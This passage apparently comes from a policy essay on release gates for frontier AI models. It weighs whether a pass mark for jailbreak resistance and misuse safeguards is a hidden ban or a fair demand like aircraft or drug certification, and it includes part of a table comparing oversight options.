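| Safety case | Depends on the review | Can cover them | Can cover them by assuming no safeguards |
| Staged release | Weeks or months | No | Only before publication |
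| Identity checks | None | Can limit which staff have access | No |
| Monitoring and repair | None | Can cover them | No |
| Disclosure body | None | No | Can warn people but can't repair their copies |

### A hidden ban or a fair demand?

Opponents can argue that a gate no developer can pass amounts to a ban. Even Anthropic doubts that anyone can prevent every universal jailbreak, so a rule that allowed none could keep every new model of this kind off the market indefinitely, though no legislature had voted for that. Scientists and security teams would go without these models, while criminals would still use downloadable ones. Developers could keep using their own models in-house, so only employees of a few companies would have the most powerful AI. Opponents can therefore argue that a government that wants a ban should propose one openly and defend it in court.

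Supporters can reply that a developer who cannot pass should not be releasing. Mark and Scher think companies should release leading models only when the government can assure the public that they are safe. Makers of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors already have to satisfy a regulator first. If every new airliner failed certification, few people would accept that as a reason to fly in one. The victims of a biological attack would never have agreed to the risk. Acting after a disaster would be too late with an engineered virus, but Mark and Scher point out that governments tend to do so. The United States, for example, created its aviation regulator after a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon.

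Opponents say that a release gate is really a ban. They are right about a gate that tolerates no jailbreaks, but their case is weaker against one with a measured pass mark. Under the example rules, a system about three times as strong as Anthropic's newest published classifiers would probably pass. That is a demanding target, but developers have made larger improvements in the past two years. A developer whose model fails can still sell it to vetted customers while improving the safeguards. Developers would have no such fallback under a training gate, so the charge is harder to answer there.
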